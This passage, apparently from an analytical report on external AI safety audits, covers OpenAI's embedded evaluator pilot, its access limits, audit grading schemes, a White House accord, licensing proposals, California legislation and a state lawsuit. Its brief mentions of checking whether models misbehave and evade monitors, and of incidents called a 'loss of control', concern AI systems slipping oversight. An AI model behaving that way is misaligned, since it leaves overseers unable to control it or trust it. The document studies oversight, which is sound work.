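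*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it can't publish what it learns from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. These terms make it harder for OpenAI to suppress a finding unnoticed, though the public still might not learn what the finding was.

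The main complaint is that OpenAI promised more access than it gave. Altman had spoken of "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. After the October dismissals, few employees with a serious concern are likely to contact the team under that rule.

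OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no standards yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, argues that an investigation is not independent if its subject controls so much of it. Mowshowitz approves of the choice of assessors and values their work, but insists that it does not fulfil Altman's pledge. His judgement seems fairer, except perhaps in Goodfire's case. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, so Mowshowitz compares its role to contract work.

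None of the four assignments is a compliance audit of OpenAI's framework. The assessors may learn a lot about whether OpenAI's models misbehave and whether its monitors work, which corresponds to the fourth step of the audit sequence. But their published tasks do not include finding out when OpenAI first forecast that Astra would reach Critical, or whether anyone objected to Astra's release.

### Grades, licences and the White House accord

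"Independent assessment" can mean six days on site or four months, so readers need a way to tell a shallow audit from a deep one. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Homewood et al., 2025) covers reviews of whether a company follows its own framework. It proposes minimalist, more ambitious and comprehensive answers to several questions, including who should conduct the review, what the reviewer should see and what the company should disclose afterwards. Anthropic's annual review is minimalist on disclosure because the company has not promised to publish anything.

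*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and colleagues, 2026) grades each audit as a whole on one of four AI Assurance Levels. The lowest level is a time-limited audit of particular systems, while the highest requires continuous verification that would remain reliable even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. OpenAI's November pilots are far below the highest level because they have fixed end dates and depend on the company providing honest records. A published grade would let readers see this without studying each contract.

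Evaluators have begun to write their own standards. Transluce will report its working conditions under AEF-1, an AI Evaluator Forum standard for minimum operating conditions. Such a standard makes restrictions easier to compare, but a small nonprofit that insists on better terms may lose the invitation to a less demanding competitor.

| Arrangement | Access | Funding | Independence | Right to publish |
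|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's annual procedural review | Not specified in the policy | Commissioned by Anthropic | No criteria in the policy | No promise of publication |
| Anthropic's external review of Risk Reports | Nearly the whole report | Not specified in the policy | Strict rules on conflicts; the Trust approves reviewers | Everything except confidential information |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic | Anthropic | Existing commercial partner | No settled standard |
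| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models, tests and transcripts | No fee; OpenAI covers computing costs | OpenAI approves staff | Own report, with redactions and nothing on internal-only models |
| White House accord | Left open | Left open | Calls for an "independent" auditor or evaluator | Left open |

President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The one-page text is voluntary, though Trump called it "morally binding". ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord, so the accord has had some effect. But a company can satisfy such a loose text with almost any outside assessment. Mowshowitz noticed that in November OpenAI cited the accord but not Altman's more demanding pledge.

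Licensing would reduce the companies' control over who examines them. Under a proposal by the policy nonprofit Fathom, a government would license independent verification organisations to test whether AI companies meet safety criteria. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues that without government oversight evaluators would depend on the companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff". A licensed auditor could lose its licence for approving a dangerous model, which gives it a reason to refuse approval even at the risk of losing a client. The scheme works only if the government checks the auditors' work and companies can't shop around for the most lenient auditor.

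Among the measures CNBC describes, California's go furthest. In September Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which establishes a framework for verification organisations, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported the bills, although OpenAI endorsed them only on the day Newsom signed them. The FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican introduced in Congress in July, would also provide for verification organisations. Licensing or registration can establish who is qualified to audit, but an auditor also needs a right to see records, funding that the company can't cut off, and permission to publish unfavourable findings.

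A court can compel more disclosure than any of the assessors can. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November, and that Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". In American civil litigation, each side can generally demand the other's relevant documents and question its staff under oath, so OpenAI could not limit the state to employees it had approved. But litigation is slow and starts only after something has gone wrong. Judges can also seal sensitive evidence, so the public may never see some of the records that the state's lawyers read.
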